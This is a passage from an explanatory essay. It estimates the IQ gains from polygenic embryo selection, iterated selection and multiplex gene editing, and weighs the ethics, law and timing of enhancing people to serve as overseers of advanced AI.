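where x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is the estimated effect of one copy. If one variant adds 0.10 IQ points per copy and another subtracts 0.04, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.16 points from the pair. The researchers then test the score on people whose data they didn't use to build it. The share of the variation in test results that it explains is called R².

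During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for about five days. It can then take a few cells from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta. A company reads the DNA and calculates the scores, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. Selection doesn't change any embryo's DNA, so parents can only choose among combinations of genes they already carry.

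### The expected gain

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so across the population the predictions from a polygenic score have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². One couple's embryos differ less than strangers do because they inherit their DNA from the same two people. If the parents are no more alike genetically than a random pair, the variance of the predictions among their embryos is half the population's, and the standard deviation is 15 × √(R²/2).

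If i(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, choosing the top-scoring embryo out of n gives

expected gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2).

With ten embryos, i(n) is about 1.54. If the score has an R² of 0.10, the selected embryo's expected advantage over an average embryo from the same couple is therefore 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5.2 IQ points.

| Embryos | i(n) | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.10 | Gain if R² = 0.20 |
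|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

Extra embryos help less and less. At an R² of 0.10, going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about three points.

The formula gives an average, and any one child could easily differ from it. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, a child from the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have a higher IQ than a child from a randomly chosen embryo about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) found that in most of the large families they studied, the child with the top genetic score for height was not the tallest.

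### Why parents would usually gain less

The formula assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, but it often doesn't. Children of well-educated parents inherit their parents' genes and also grow up in their homes, so a score can pick up variants that are merely more common in advantaged families. These variants don't help in choosing between two embryos that would grow up in the same home.

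Emily Merchant of UC Davis points out that the latest score for how far people go in school explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. If a score for intelligence weakened as much, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall from 6.3 points to 3.6. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of the industry, reports that such drops are common for cognitive and social traits but that most other traits show little difference. It also says that couples who resemble each other in a trait may have embryos that vary less in it, which leaves less to select from.

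Herasight, a North Carolina company that sells embryo scores, reports a much smaller drop. It tested its intelligence score on 4,642 pairs of siblings and found that the score's effect within families was about 88% as large as in the population. The company had left data on schooling out of the score because such data predict poorly within families. But its own employees ran the test, and it keeps secret exactly how the score is built, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

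Scores tend to predict less well in people of non-European ancestry because researchers have built most of them from the DNA of people of European descent. A variant in the score often has no effect itself but sits near one that does, and the two may not occur together in other populations. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour. Herasight's score kept about 66% of its strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, although the East Asian American group had only 136 children. At 59%, a gain of 5.2 points would shrink to about 3 points.

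The expected gain also shrinks because some embryos don't lead to a birth. If each of ten embryos has a 50% chance of doing so, and the parents work down the ranking until one succeeds, the expected gain falls from 5.2 points to about 3.8. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern modelled such losses using data from two groups of IVF patients and the much weaker scores of 2016, and found realistic gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points.

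Finally, parents care about more than IQ. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, covers why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If a couple weighted intelligence and an unrelated health score equally, the IQ gain would drop from 5.2 points to 3.6.

### From 2.5 points to 14

Published estimates of the gain differ mostly because they assume different polygenic scores. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated a gain of about 11.5 points from choosing one embryo in ten. They assumed a future score that captured most of the genetic influence on intelligence, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.5 in the formula. Karavani and colleagues used the scores available in 2019 and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. The formula gives the same figure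 for five embryos and an R² of 0.04.

Herasight's claims lie between the two. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, quotes a Herasight scientist as saying that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the range at 6 to 9. Part of this gain comes from a standard correction for a noisy test. The siblings took a test of only 13 questions, which makes any predictor look weaker than it is. The correction raises the expected gain with ten embryos from about 5.8 points to 7.4. Even with the correction, a couple would need about 20 embryos to expect 9 points, and few couples have that many.

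The largest figure, about 14 IQ points, comes from Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that charges about $6,000 to score up to 20 embryos. Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (2026) is typical of the coverage. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) traces the number to a technical document that Nucleus published in September. Nucleus expects a difference of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who skip the test wouldn't normally end up with the lowest, and the company estimates a gain of 7.2 points over an average embryo.

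Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variation within families, based on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. The formula correctly gives a gain of 7.1 points for an R² of 0.19, but the 19% itself is doubtful. Komando mentions an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points. With ten embryos, that would mean an R² of about 0.09, roughly half what the company reports. Nobody has tested either figure on children born after this kind of selection.

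Radar Digital reports that on 11 September the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found no adequate evidence that the company could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening of embryos. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, contrasts polygenic screening with the reliable tests for single-gene diseases and extra chromosomes, and describes scientists as divided over the new services.

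Nucleus sometimes advertises a smaller figure than its headline number. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes a sample report on the company's website that lists a future child's IQ as "+2 points".

A gain of five IQ points won't enable an ordinary reviewer to judge superhuman research, but it could increase the number of exceptional people, because small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos using a score with an R² of 0.10, the share of children with an IQ above 160 would roughly triple, assuming the bell curve holds that far out. But only about 2% of American babies are born through IVF. If all of their parents, and no others, used selection, the number of such children would rise by about 4%.

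### Selecting more than once

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's survey *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) covers ways to do much better. He calls a method "strong" if it could add at least 30 IQ points or greatly reduce the risk of several diseases. Ordinary selection can't do this, since with an R² of 0.10, a couple would need more than a quintillion embryos to expect a 30-point gain.

Repeated selection gets around this by fitting several generations into one laboratory project. Scientists would choose the best of a group of embryos, grow stem cells from it, turn those cells into eggs or sperm, and combine them with eggs or sperm from other chosen embryos. They would then repeat the process with the new embryos. Nobody would be born until the last round, so a generation might take months rather than decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in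 ten could add at most 65 points. That estimate again assumes a nearly ideal score. With an R² of 0.10, the limit would be below 30.

Another approach is to choose chromosomes instead of embryos. Each parent has two copies of 23 chromosomes and normally passes on a random mixture of each pair. If scientists could build an embryo from the better copy in every pair, and all chromosomes mattered equally, the expected gain at an R² of 0.10 would be about 18 points, more than three times the gain from choosing among ten embryos. A couple would need about 70 trillion embryos to find the same combination by luck. But scientists would have to pick out single chromosomes and move them intact. Benson-Tilsen says this is difficult because chromosomes are tiny, sorting machines would probably break them, and the DNA in sperm is packed too tightly to get at easily.

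He argues that the main bottleneck is giving a cell the right epigenetic state, rather than the scores or making a cell with the desired DNA. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on and around DNA that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different marks at dozens of important sites, and an embryo needs both sets to develop normally. The body puts these marks in place while eggs and sperm mature, the stage that most laboratory methods would have to replace.

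Cloning shows that incorrect epigenetic marks can kill an animal before or soon after birth. To make Dolly the sheep, scientists put the nuclei of 277 adult udder cells into eggs. Only 29 grew far enough to transfer to ewes, and one lamb was born. Benson-Tilsen cites research in which an average of 42% of cloned calves died within 150 days of birth. These animals had ordinary DNA, so a human embryo with an excellent polygenic score could fail in the same way if its marks were wrong.

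Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs and sperm made in the laboratory, but they relied on tissue from other mice. At the time of the survey, nobody had established the full set of maternal or paternal marks in human cells outside the body. Chromosome selection might avoid most of this problem, because scientists could take chromosomes from natural eggs or sperm that already carry the right marks.

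Benson-Tilsen says that he isn't a biologist, that his survey probably contains errors and that his estimates come from simplified simulations. His claim about the bottleneck is still fairly safe, because the cloning results support it directly. It is much less certain that scientists could remove the bottleneck as soon as he expects. The 30-point figure also assumes that polygenic scores stay accurate for combinations of variants that no living person has. Animal breeders have pushed traits such as milk yield far beyond their original range, which suggests that predictions can hold up over large changes, but the animals' health has sometimes suffered.

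### Editing many sites

Gene editing would let parents give a child variants that neither of them carries. *How to Make Superbabies* sets out a roadmap for editing many sites at once to change traits ranging from diabetes risk to intelligence. If each edit added an average of 0.2 IQ points, a 30-point gain would take 150 edits.

It would probably take more than 150 edits, because a polygenic score doesn't show which DNA letters to change. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant can predict intelligence just because it is near one that affects it. This hardly matters for embryo selection, which keeps whole stretches of DNA together. But changing the wrong letter would gain nothing, so if half the chosen letters were wrong, 300 edits would be needed instead of 150.

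Experiments on human embryos in 2026 give some idea of how reliable a single edit is. Earlier attempts used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, something embryos do poorly. Zimmer (2026) describes an experiment in which the repair failed in about half of the embryos, some of which lost an entire chromosome. A newer tool, the base editor, nicks one strand and changes a single letter.

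A team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University tried base editing on a gene that affects cholesterol and on two genes for a form of haemoglobin. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, reported the results in June:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Cells with both copies of the cholesterol gene edited | 47 of 77 (61%) |
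| Cells with one copy edited | 18 of 77 (23%) |
| Cells with neither copy edited | 12 of 77 (16%) |
| Embryos whose cells differed from one another at that gene | 7 of 9 |
| Suspected wrong sites that the haemoglobin editor also changed | 11 of 14 |
| Fertilised eggs that developed well after receiving the editor as a protein | 8 of 25 |
| Fertilised eggs that developed past the first few divisions after receiving it as RNA | 0 of 19 |

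The errors at wrong sites depended heavily on the guide, the short piece of RNA that directs the editor to its target. At the worst site, the haemoglobin guide produced unwanted edits in about 37% of the DNA sequences analysed, not far below the rate at the intended site. The cholesterol guide produced almost none. Choosing guides carefully could therefore prevent many of these errors, though an embryo with 150 edits would need 150 good guides.

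An embryo whose cells don't all have the same DNA is called a mosaic. A clinic tests cells from the future placenta, but the baby grows from other cells, which in a mosaic may not have the same edits. Parents therefore couldn't rely on a test to reject embryos whose editing had failed. Jerabek and colleagues think that injecting the editor earlier, before the fertilised egg copies its DNA, might avoid mosaics.

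The June paper reported no large deletions at the edited sites, but the version published in *Nature* on 9 September did. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that they occurred much less often than with CRISPR-Cas9. The two results aren't far apart, since finding none in 124 samples is compatible with a true rate of about one in 40. In some experiments, the edit reached every cell of the embryo and development looked normal. But Egli concluded that it is "currently not possible" to use the technique safely to have children.

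Small error rates compound over many edits. If each of ten edits independently reached both copies 61% of the time, only 0.7% of cells would have all ten edits in both copies. If each edit carried a 1% risk of a large deletion, 150 edits would produce at least one large deletion 78% of the time.

Supporters of editing have a good answer to this arithmetic, which is that scientists could edit stem cells in a dish over many rounds, read their DNA after each round and keep only the cells without errors. They would then make an embryo from the best cell. But first they would have to give that cell the epigenetic marks of an egg or sperm, which nobody can yet do. Herasight, which would have an interest in the technology, also expects that editing many sites at once is quite a few years away, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

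### How long AI would have to wait

A child conceived early in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, about the age at which a gifted researcher begins to do independent work. Einstein published special relativity at 26 and completed general relativity at 36, an age the child will reach in 2063.

AI is improving much faster than children grow up. In the second half of 2026, AI systems found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and proved the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. The earlier example used invented rates, with AI gaining 100 rating points a year and enhancement adding 200 points once. At those rates, overseers who took 25 years to grow up would start work 2,300 points behind and succeed about once in 560,000 attempts. Genetic enhancement therefore can't provide overseers for AI systems that keep improving in the meantime.

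Its more serious advocates agree. A grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, which seeks to speed up human genetic engineering, describes delaying artificial general intelligence until people can solve alignment as "the only hope". The necessary halt would be very long. Suppose the enhanced researchers start at 25 and need ten years to work out how to build AI safely:

| First children conceived | They turn 25 | They finish the theory | Years from 2027 |
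|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2052 | 2062 | 35 |
| 2037 | 2062 | 2072 | 45 |
| 2047 | 2072 | 2082 | 55 |

The first row is possible only with ordinary embryo selection, which adds far too little for Yudkowsky and Soares's purpose. The other rows fit Benson-Tilsen's view that the stronger methods could plausibly become feasible within about two decades of his survey. These rows leave no time to check whether the first enhanced children are healthy and as able as predicted. If doctors waited until the first children turned ten before using the method widely, most of the researchers would arrive a decade later.

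The halt wouldn't have to start in 2027 if dangerous AI is still some way off. If AI companies couldn't build it until 2037, the halt could start then and be ten years shorter, or 35 or 45 years for the last two rows. Researchers might also start younger or work faster. With a method ready in 2037, researchers who began at 20 and finished in five years would have their theory in 2062, so AI companies would still have to stop for 25 years.

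## The ethics of enhancing people to oversee AI

Philosophers were debating whether to make people more intelligent long before anyone suggested doing it for AI safety. Most of them had in mind people who would themselves benefit. When overseers are enhanced, most of the benefit goes to everyone else, while the enhanced person bears the risks. Some well-known arguments for enhancement therefore have little bearing on overseers, and some objections become stronger.

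### Choosing the child with the best prospects

Julian Savulescu proposed a principle in 2001 that he called procreative beneficence. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, describe it as a significant moral reason to select the child likely to enjoy the most well-being, given his or her genes. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Parents who can choose among embryos have a reason to care how well their child's life will go.
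2. Intelligence and other traits unrelated to disease affect how well a life goes.
3. Choosing one embryo over another wrongs nobody.
4. So parents have a significant moral reason to choose the embryo with the best expected life.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu confuses reasons with obligations. You may have a reason to learn the piano, but you do nothing wrong if you don't. People also disagree about which life is best, for instance whether a brilliant and restless life is better than a contented one. In a racist society, children with lighter skin may have easier lives, so parents who followed Savulescu's principle would select for lighter skin, which Sparrow calls complicity with oppression.

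In a related objection, disability-rights advocates argue that much of the disadvantage of a disability comes from stairs, employers and other people's attitudes, and that society should change those instead of selecting against people. They also argue that selection insults people who already live with the trait. Selecting for intelligence would most insult people with intellectual disabilities, and some of its supporters have made the insult worse. Sandel's *The Case Against Perfection* (2004) quotes James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, as saying he would call real stupidity a disease.

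Savulescu and Kahane reply that they place no special value on being normal. On their account, a trait is a disability only to the extent that it makes a particular person's life go worse in particular circumstances. This answers the charge that they look down on unusual bodies and minds, but not Sparrow's objection, because a person's circumstances include other people's prejudices.

Procreative beneficence concerns the child's own well-being, so it gives parents no reason to produce overseers. Suppose one embryo has a predicted IQ five points above its siblings' and a much higher risk of severe depression. Parents who care about their child's well-being might well choose another embryo, even though a programme that needed alignment researchers might prefer the first.

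### Sandel's objection and the reversal test

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks the usual objections to enhancement miss the point. If only the rich can afford it, governments can subsidise it. Enhancement doesn't rob children of the freedom to choose their traits either, since nobody chooses their own genes. His own argument is about attitudes:

1. Parents can't choose what their children will be like, and accepting this teaches them humility.
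2. Parents who design their children are trying to master something they should accept as a gift.
3. People who regard talent as luck have a reason to share its rewards with the less lucky, and they would lose that reason if talent came from deliberate choice.
4. So enhancing healthy children is objectionable even if it is safe, fair and voluntary.

An obvious reply is that parents already shape their children with tutors and piano lessons. Sandel agrees that this resembles enhancement, but concludes that high-pressure parenting is wrong too. He accepts medicine because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish. But medicine and enhancement are hard to separate for intelligence, which varies continuously, with no obvious point at which low ability becomes an illness. His third premise is a prediction that he admits is speculative. The opposite is also possible, because if parents could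 buy talent, people whose parents couldn't afford it would have an even clearer claim to help.

A programme to create overseers comes close to what Sandel fears, since it would treat children as a means to someone else's ends. But people who supported it because they feared for everyone's lives wouldn't be seeking perfection, and many of them would prefer that it weren't needed.

Other opponents predict that more intelligence would have bad consequences, such as better weapons or more competition. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that many of these people simply prefer things as they are. The paper cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with frequent cuts. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with frequent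 cuts, 58% preferred to keep their service and about 6% chose the more reliable one.

To apply the test to intelligence:

1. Find someone who thinks that raising it would make the world worse.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would make the world better.
3. If she says no, she must think that the present level is better than any nearby one.
4. Ask her why. Few of the possible levels can be the best in their neighbourhood, so without a good explanation we should suspect that she is biased towards the status quo.

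She might reply that evolution has already found the best level, that the change would cost too much, that the risks are too great, or that we owe nothing to people who don't yet exist. Bostrom and Ord reject all four replies for intelligence. For example, evolution favoured reproduction in a very different environment, and more intelligent people could protect everyone from other risks. They accept that some proposals fail their test, such as making everyone four inches taller, which would mean changing clothes and buildings for no clear benefit.

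They also give a second version of the argument. Suppose a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and a safe gene therapy exactly makes up for the loss. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were before the poison. If it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, then the higher level of intelligence seems better, and people had a reason to want the therapy even without the poison.

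The tests have limits that matter for overseers. Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences and leave open whether enhancement is wrong for other reasons, such as violating someone's rights. They also say that the test is less decisive for large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. It therefore supports a gain of five IQ points much more strongly than creating people a step or two beyond Einstein. An opponent who cares about equality can consistently reject both raising and lowering the intelligence of an averagely well-off person, because either change would make society less equal. Sandel may pass the test too, since he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they do now.

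### When a job depends on enhancement

An adult can consent to a drug or an implant, but that consent may not be free. Suppose the payments company keeps only reviewers who take a stimulant. The refund engineer can refuse, but she will lose her salary. If consent is free only when refusing leaves a person with an acceptable alternative, hers isn't free unless she can easily find another job.

Employers can answer that many jobs place demands on workers' bodies. Hospitals require vaccinations, and commercial divers accept a risk of decompression sickness. We don't usually call this coercion if the demand is necessary for the work, the risk is proportionate, and no milder measure would work. The stimulant doesn't meet these conditions, because its measured benefits are small and the company could give its reviewers more rest instead.

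Armed forces have the longest experience with this problem. German forces had issued more than 35 million methamphetamine tablets by 1941, according to *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* reports that the French army let its doctors prescribe modafinil to sleep-deprived pilots and mechanics in 1991, a year before France registered the drug for narcolepsy.

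The best-known case is from Afghanistan, where two American pilots mistakenly killed four Canadian soldiers and injured eight others. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* reports that the pilots had been taking Dexedrine, an amphetamine known as a "go pill". The Air Force's consent form from that period described the pills as voluntary but warned that a commander could ground a pilot who declined them. The pilots' lawyers blamed the pills. The Air Force rejected that defence and fined and reprimanded the pilot who dropped the bomb. He took the blame for a decision he had made on medication his employer supplied, though nobody can establish whether he would have acted differently without it.

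Civil aviation doesn't endorse such stimulants. *Fatigue in Aviation* explains the difference from military practice partly by the stakes, since cancelling a military flight may endanger troops on the ground, and partly by closer medical supervision in the armed forces. Even for military use, it recommends stimulants only as a last resort, because they hide tiredness without curing it. By this standard, a company that reviews refund code should hire another reviewer instead of using stimulants, while a government team trying to contain a dangerous AI system overnight would have a better case for them.

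Overseers also differ from pilots in that their job is to refuse. *Prefrontal electrical stimulation in non-depressed reduces levels of reported negative affects* discusses the concern that enhancers could weaken the moral responsibility of soldiers, who have a duty to obey the rules of engagement. A drug might make an overseer quicker and more alert but also more compliant or less troubled by harm, and so less willing to stop a release that her superiors wanted. An employer who tested only her speed and accuracy wouldn't notice that loss of willingness.

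Pressure can also come from colleagues. Sandel describes sports teams whose players criticise anyone they see as "playing naked", meaning without stimulants. If some reviewers took a drug and got through 60 changes a day instead of 48, managers might start to expect 60 from everyone, even with a written policy that the drug was optional.

Harm may appear only after years of use, when the engineer has changed jobs and can't prove what caused it. If one user in 200 eventually suffers harm costing $400,000, the average cost is $2,000 per user. A company that doesn't have to pay this will find the drug more attractive than it should. The company could pay $2,000 per user into a fund that compensates users without requiring proof of fault, as many governments do for vaccine injuries.

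People who agree to an enhancement should also be able to stop. With a drug they usually can, though they may lose their jobs or have become dependent on it. Removing an implant requires surgery, and people are sometimes made to give one up against their wishes. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. When its maker ran out of money, surgeons removed it even though she had tried to buy it. She said she had lost part of herself. An employer who owned an overseer's implant could threaten the overseer with the same loss.

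A country that relied on a few enhanced overseers would have a strong motive not to let them leave. Governments conscript people in wartime, so forcing overseers to stay is conceivable, but conscripts are eventually discharged. A fair scheme would need to guarantee in advance that overseers could resign and that those who did would keep the implant, its maintenance and any medical care.

### Children conceived for a purpose

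Children can't consent to being enhanced. That doesn't by itself rule enhancement out, since no child agrees to be born or to have particular genes. But it does mean that those who decide for a child must be able to justify the decision by her interests and not only by other people's.

One objection is that such a child would be a mere tool. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. This allows having a child partly for a purpose, and parents have long had children partly to help on the farm, look after them in old age or keep a sibling company. In 2000 a couple in Colorado had a son, Adam Nash, from an embryo they chose partly because blood from his umbilical cord could treat his sister's fatal anaemia. They also wanted another child, and collecting the blood did him no harm.

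A child enhanced to oversee AI would be contributing her working life. Whether people used her merely as a means would depend largely on how they responded if she wanted another career, such as playing the cello. Loving parents would pay for her lessons, but a programme's funders would have reasons not to. Suppose the funders need 100 researchers, and 2% of the enhanced children would freely choose to work on AI safety. The programme would have to enhance 5,000 children. If the funders could push half of the children into the field, it would have to enhance only 200.

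In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". He meant that some rights, such as the right to choose an occupation, belong to the adult the child will become, and that parents violate them if they close off those choices too early. High intelligence in itself opens more careers than it closes, so the danger lies in the upbringing. A girl who learns at twelve that she was conceived to help prevent human extinction may not feel free to become a cellist, even if everyone tells her she is.

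Sandel's point that nobody chooses their own genes answers part of Feinberg's argument. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks it still matters whether parents chose them, because a daughter can argue with her parents about how they raised her and reject their plans, but she can't argue with a decision they have already made about her genes. However, she can still reject what they hoped she would do with her intelligence.

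The method also affects whether she could claim to have been harmed. If her parents selected her embryo, she would otherwise not have existed, so it is hard to say that selection made her worse off, provided her life is worth living. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. But if scientists edited an embryo that would otherwise have become a healthy child, and a wrong edit gave her a disease, they plainly harmed her. The first edited children would bear the greatest risk, because doctors would learn from their injuries.

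In the least troubling version, there would be no programme to produce overseers. Parents would choose enhancement for their children's own sake, and some of the children might later decide to work on AI. This avoids most of the charge of using children, but it would produce fewer alignment researchers, and nobody could be sure of getting them.

### Unequal access and the history of eugenics

Embryo screening already costs more than most families can easily afford. Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, according to D'Agostino, on top of about $15,000 for an IVF cycle, so screening ten embryos would bring the total to about $40,000. Nucleus Genomics charges about the same for a package that includes IVF. In autumn 2025, according to Fechtel, Nucleus advertised in New York's subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". Parents who can't afford the service may feel they have failed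 their children before birth.

Bostrom and Ord answer this objection with another reversal. Hardly anyone thinks the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage, so those who think a slight gain for the rich would make it worse need to explain why. They also ask whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read until everyone could. Such comparisons are strongest when the benefits spread, as the benefits of literacy did. A large advantage that parents could pass on to their descendants might not spread that way.

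Unequal intelligence between overseers and everyone else might be acceptable if it served the people who had less of it. Patients benefit from a surgeon's skill without having it themselves, and everyone would benefit from a solution to alignment, whoever found it. Unequal power is a harder problem, because the enhanced group would have both authority over a dangerous technology and knowledge that others couldn't easily check. The people who build advanced AI could also end up owning the technology used to produce its overseers. D'Agostino reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early investor in the embryo-screening company Genomic Prediction and has backed Preventive, a start-up that researches embryo editing.

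Governments have a terrible record of trying to improve their populations' genes. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them labelled feeble-minded by officials, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 before it began killing disabled people. Defenders of enhancement usually say the coercion was what made this wrong. In what its supporters call liberal eugenics, parents choose for themselves and the state stays neutral about what kind of children they should have.

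Sandel doubts that removing the coercion is enough. In 1980 the philanthropist Robert Graham opened a sperm bank meant to breed exceptionally intelligent children from Nobel laureates. Few laureates agreed to donate, so he turned to promising young scientists, and the bank closed in 1999. He forced nobody, yet many people find the project repugnant. Sandel's explanation is that designing children is wrong in itself. Another explanation is that Graham ranked people's worth by their genes, which parents who want a healthy or clever child need not do.

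Liberal eugenics couldn't justify a state programme to produce overseers, because the state would be paying for one trait to serve one public goal. The programme's supporters could reply that vaccination also changes people's bodies for a public goal. The comparison is fair as long as the programme is voluntary, but a government that paid only for embryos above a certain predicted IQ would find it hard to persuade people who weren't selected that it valued them equally.

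### Intelligence without better morals

In 2008 Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson warned that making people more intelligent could be dangerous if their morals stayed the same. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument before attacking it. In brief:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than equally great good.
2. Science lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science.
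3. In a large population, a few people will want to cause such harm.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to prevent this.
5. So until somebody can, cognitive enhancement makes catastrophe more likely in this respect.

Harris rejects the first premise, citing a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner and probably saved nearly 300 people within minutes. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that such opportunities are rare, whereas almost any driver could plough into a crowd today. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly every card in place to stay up but falls when one is removed. Their argument is stronger than Harris's, and it applies well to AI. Keeping a dangerous model secure takes hundreds of precautions, but one researcher can defeat them all by copying it for the wrong person.

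Harris's other replies are stronger. He argues that catastrophes also come from stupidity, negligence, disease and asteroids, and that more intelligent people could prevent some of them. Holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement works would lead to more deaths in the meantime. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that faster science may make moral enhancement possible, a point Gordon and Ragonese develop in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu respond that they never proposed to wait. They want researchers to pursue both, and they said only that cognitive enhancement makes things worse in one respect, not overall.

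Cognitive and moral enhancement may not be separable. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that improving someone's thinking partly means developing moral qualities in them. Harris regards education and clearer thinking as the only reliable forms of moral enhancement so far. He also fears that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy freedom and with it virtue. Persson and Savulescu reply that treated people would act for the same reasons as good people do now, and that nobody thinks good people are less free than others.

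This argument counts more heavily against enhanced overseers the more of them there are. Suppose one enhanced person in 10,000 would use her abilities to cause a catastrophe and could succeed. The chance that a group contains at least one such person is 1% for 100 people, 63% for 10,000 and almost 100% for a million. A small, carefully chosen group is therefore safer in this respect, but it concentrates power and is less fair than making enhancement more widely available.

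### What the law allows

Most major jurisdictions forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. They differ much more over choosing among unedited ones:

| Country | Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Choosing an embryo by predicted IQ |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Regulator can't consider applications for trials | No federal ban; companies sell the service |
| United Kingdom | Crime | Not allowed; clinics may test only for serious conditions |
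| Germany | Crime | Not allowed; testing only for serious hereditary disease or likely stillbirth or miscarriage |
| France | Prohibited | Not allowed; testing only for serious hereditary disease |
| China | Crime since 2021 | Health rules limit testing to medical purposes |
| Japan | Crime under a law passed in 2026 | Professional rules limit testing to medical purposes |

The American ban is indirect. Since late 2015, a clause in the Food and Drug Administration's annual funding has stopped the agency from considering trials that involve heritable changes to embryos. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, wants to show that editing out disease genes would do more good than harm. Private laboratories can still edit embryos for research.

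Japan's parliament passed its law on 17 July. Anyone who puts an edited embryo into a womb faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). The law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, so it would rule out repeated selection as well as editing. Basic research into disease remains legal, but researchers must submit a plan to the government and wait 60 days before starting.

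In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. No law specifically covered this, so a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later changed its criminal law. France is due to revise its bioethics law, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses what might change for embryo research.

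People can get round national rules. In 2025 some British couples obtained their embryos' raw DNA data and sent it to an American company for scoring, which British clinics can't offer. A government that wanted enhanced overseers could change its own law, but it couldn't stop other countries from enhancing people for less peaceful purposes.

### The emergency argument

All these objections might seem minor beside the possible death of everyone. Bostrom and Ord suggested in 2006 that reducing the overall risk to humanity could be a strong reason to develop cognitive enhancement as soon as possible. Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

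1. Advanced AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. Enhanced people would reduce that risk, and they would arrive in time.
3. Nothing less objectionable would reduce it as much.
4. A large enough reduction in risk outweighs the moral objections.

Even a small chance of success can appear to have a very large expected benefit. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if nobody solves alignment. Suppose also that a strong genetic method has a 20% chance of working, a halt has a 10% chance of lasting long enough, the enhanced researchers have a 30% chance of succeeding, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.03 percentage point reduction in risk, which for eight billion people is equivalent to saving 2.4 million lives in expectation.

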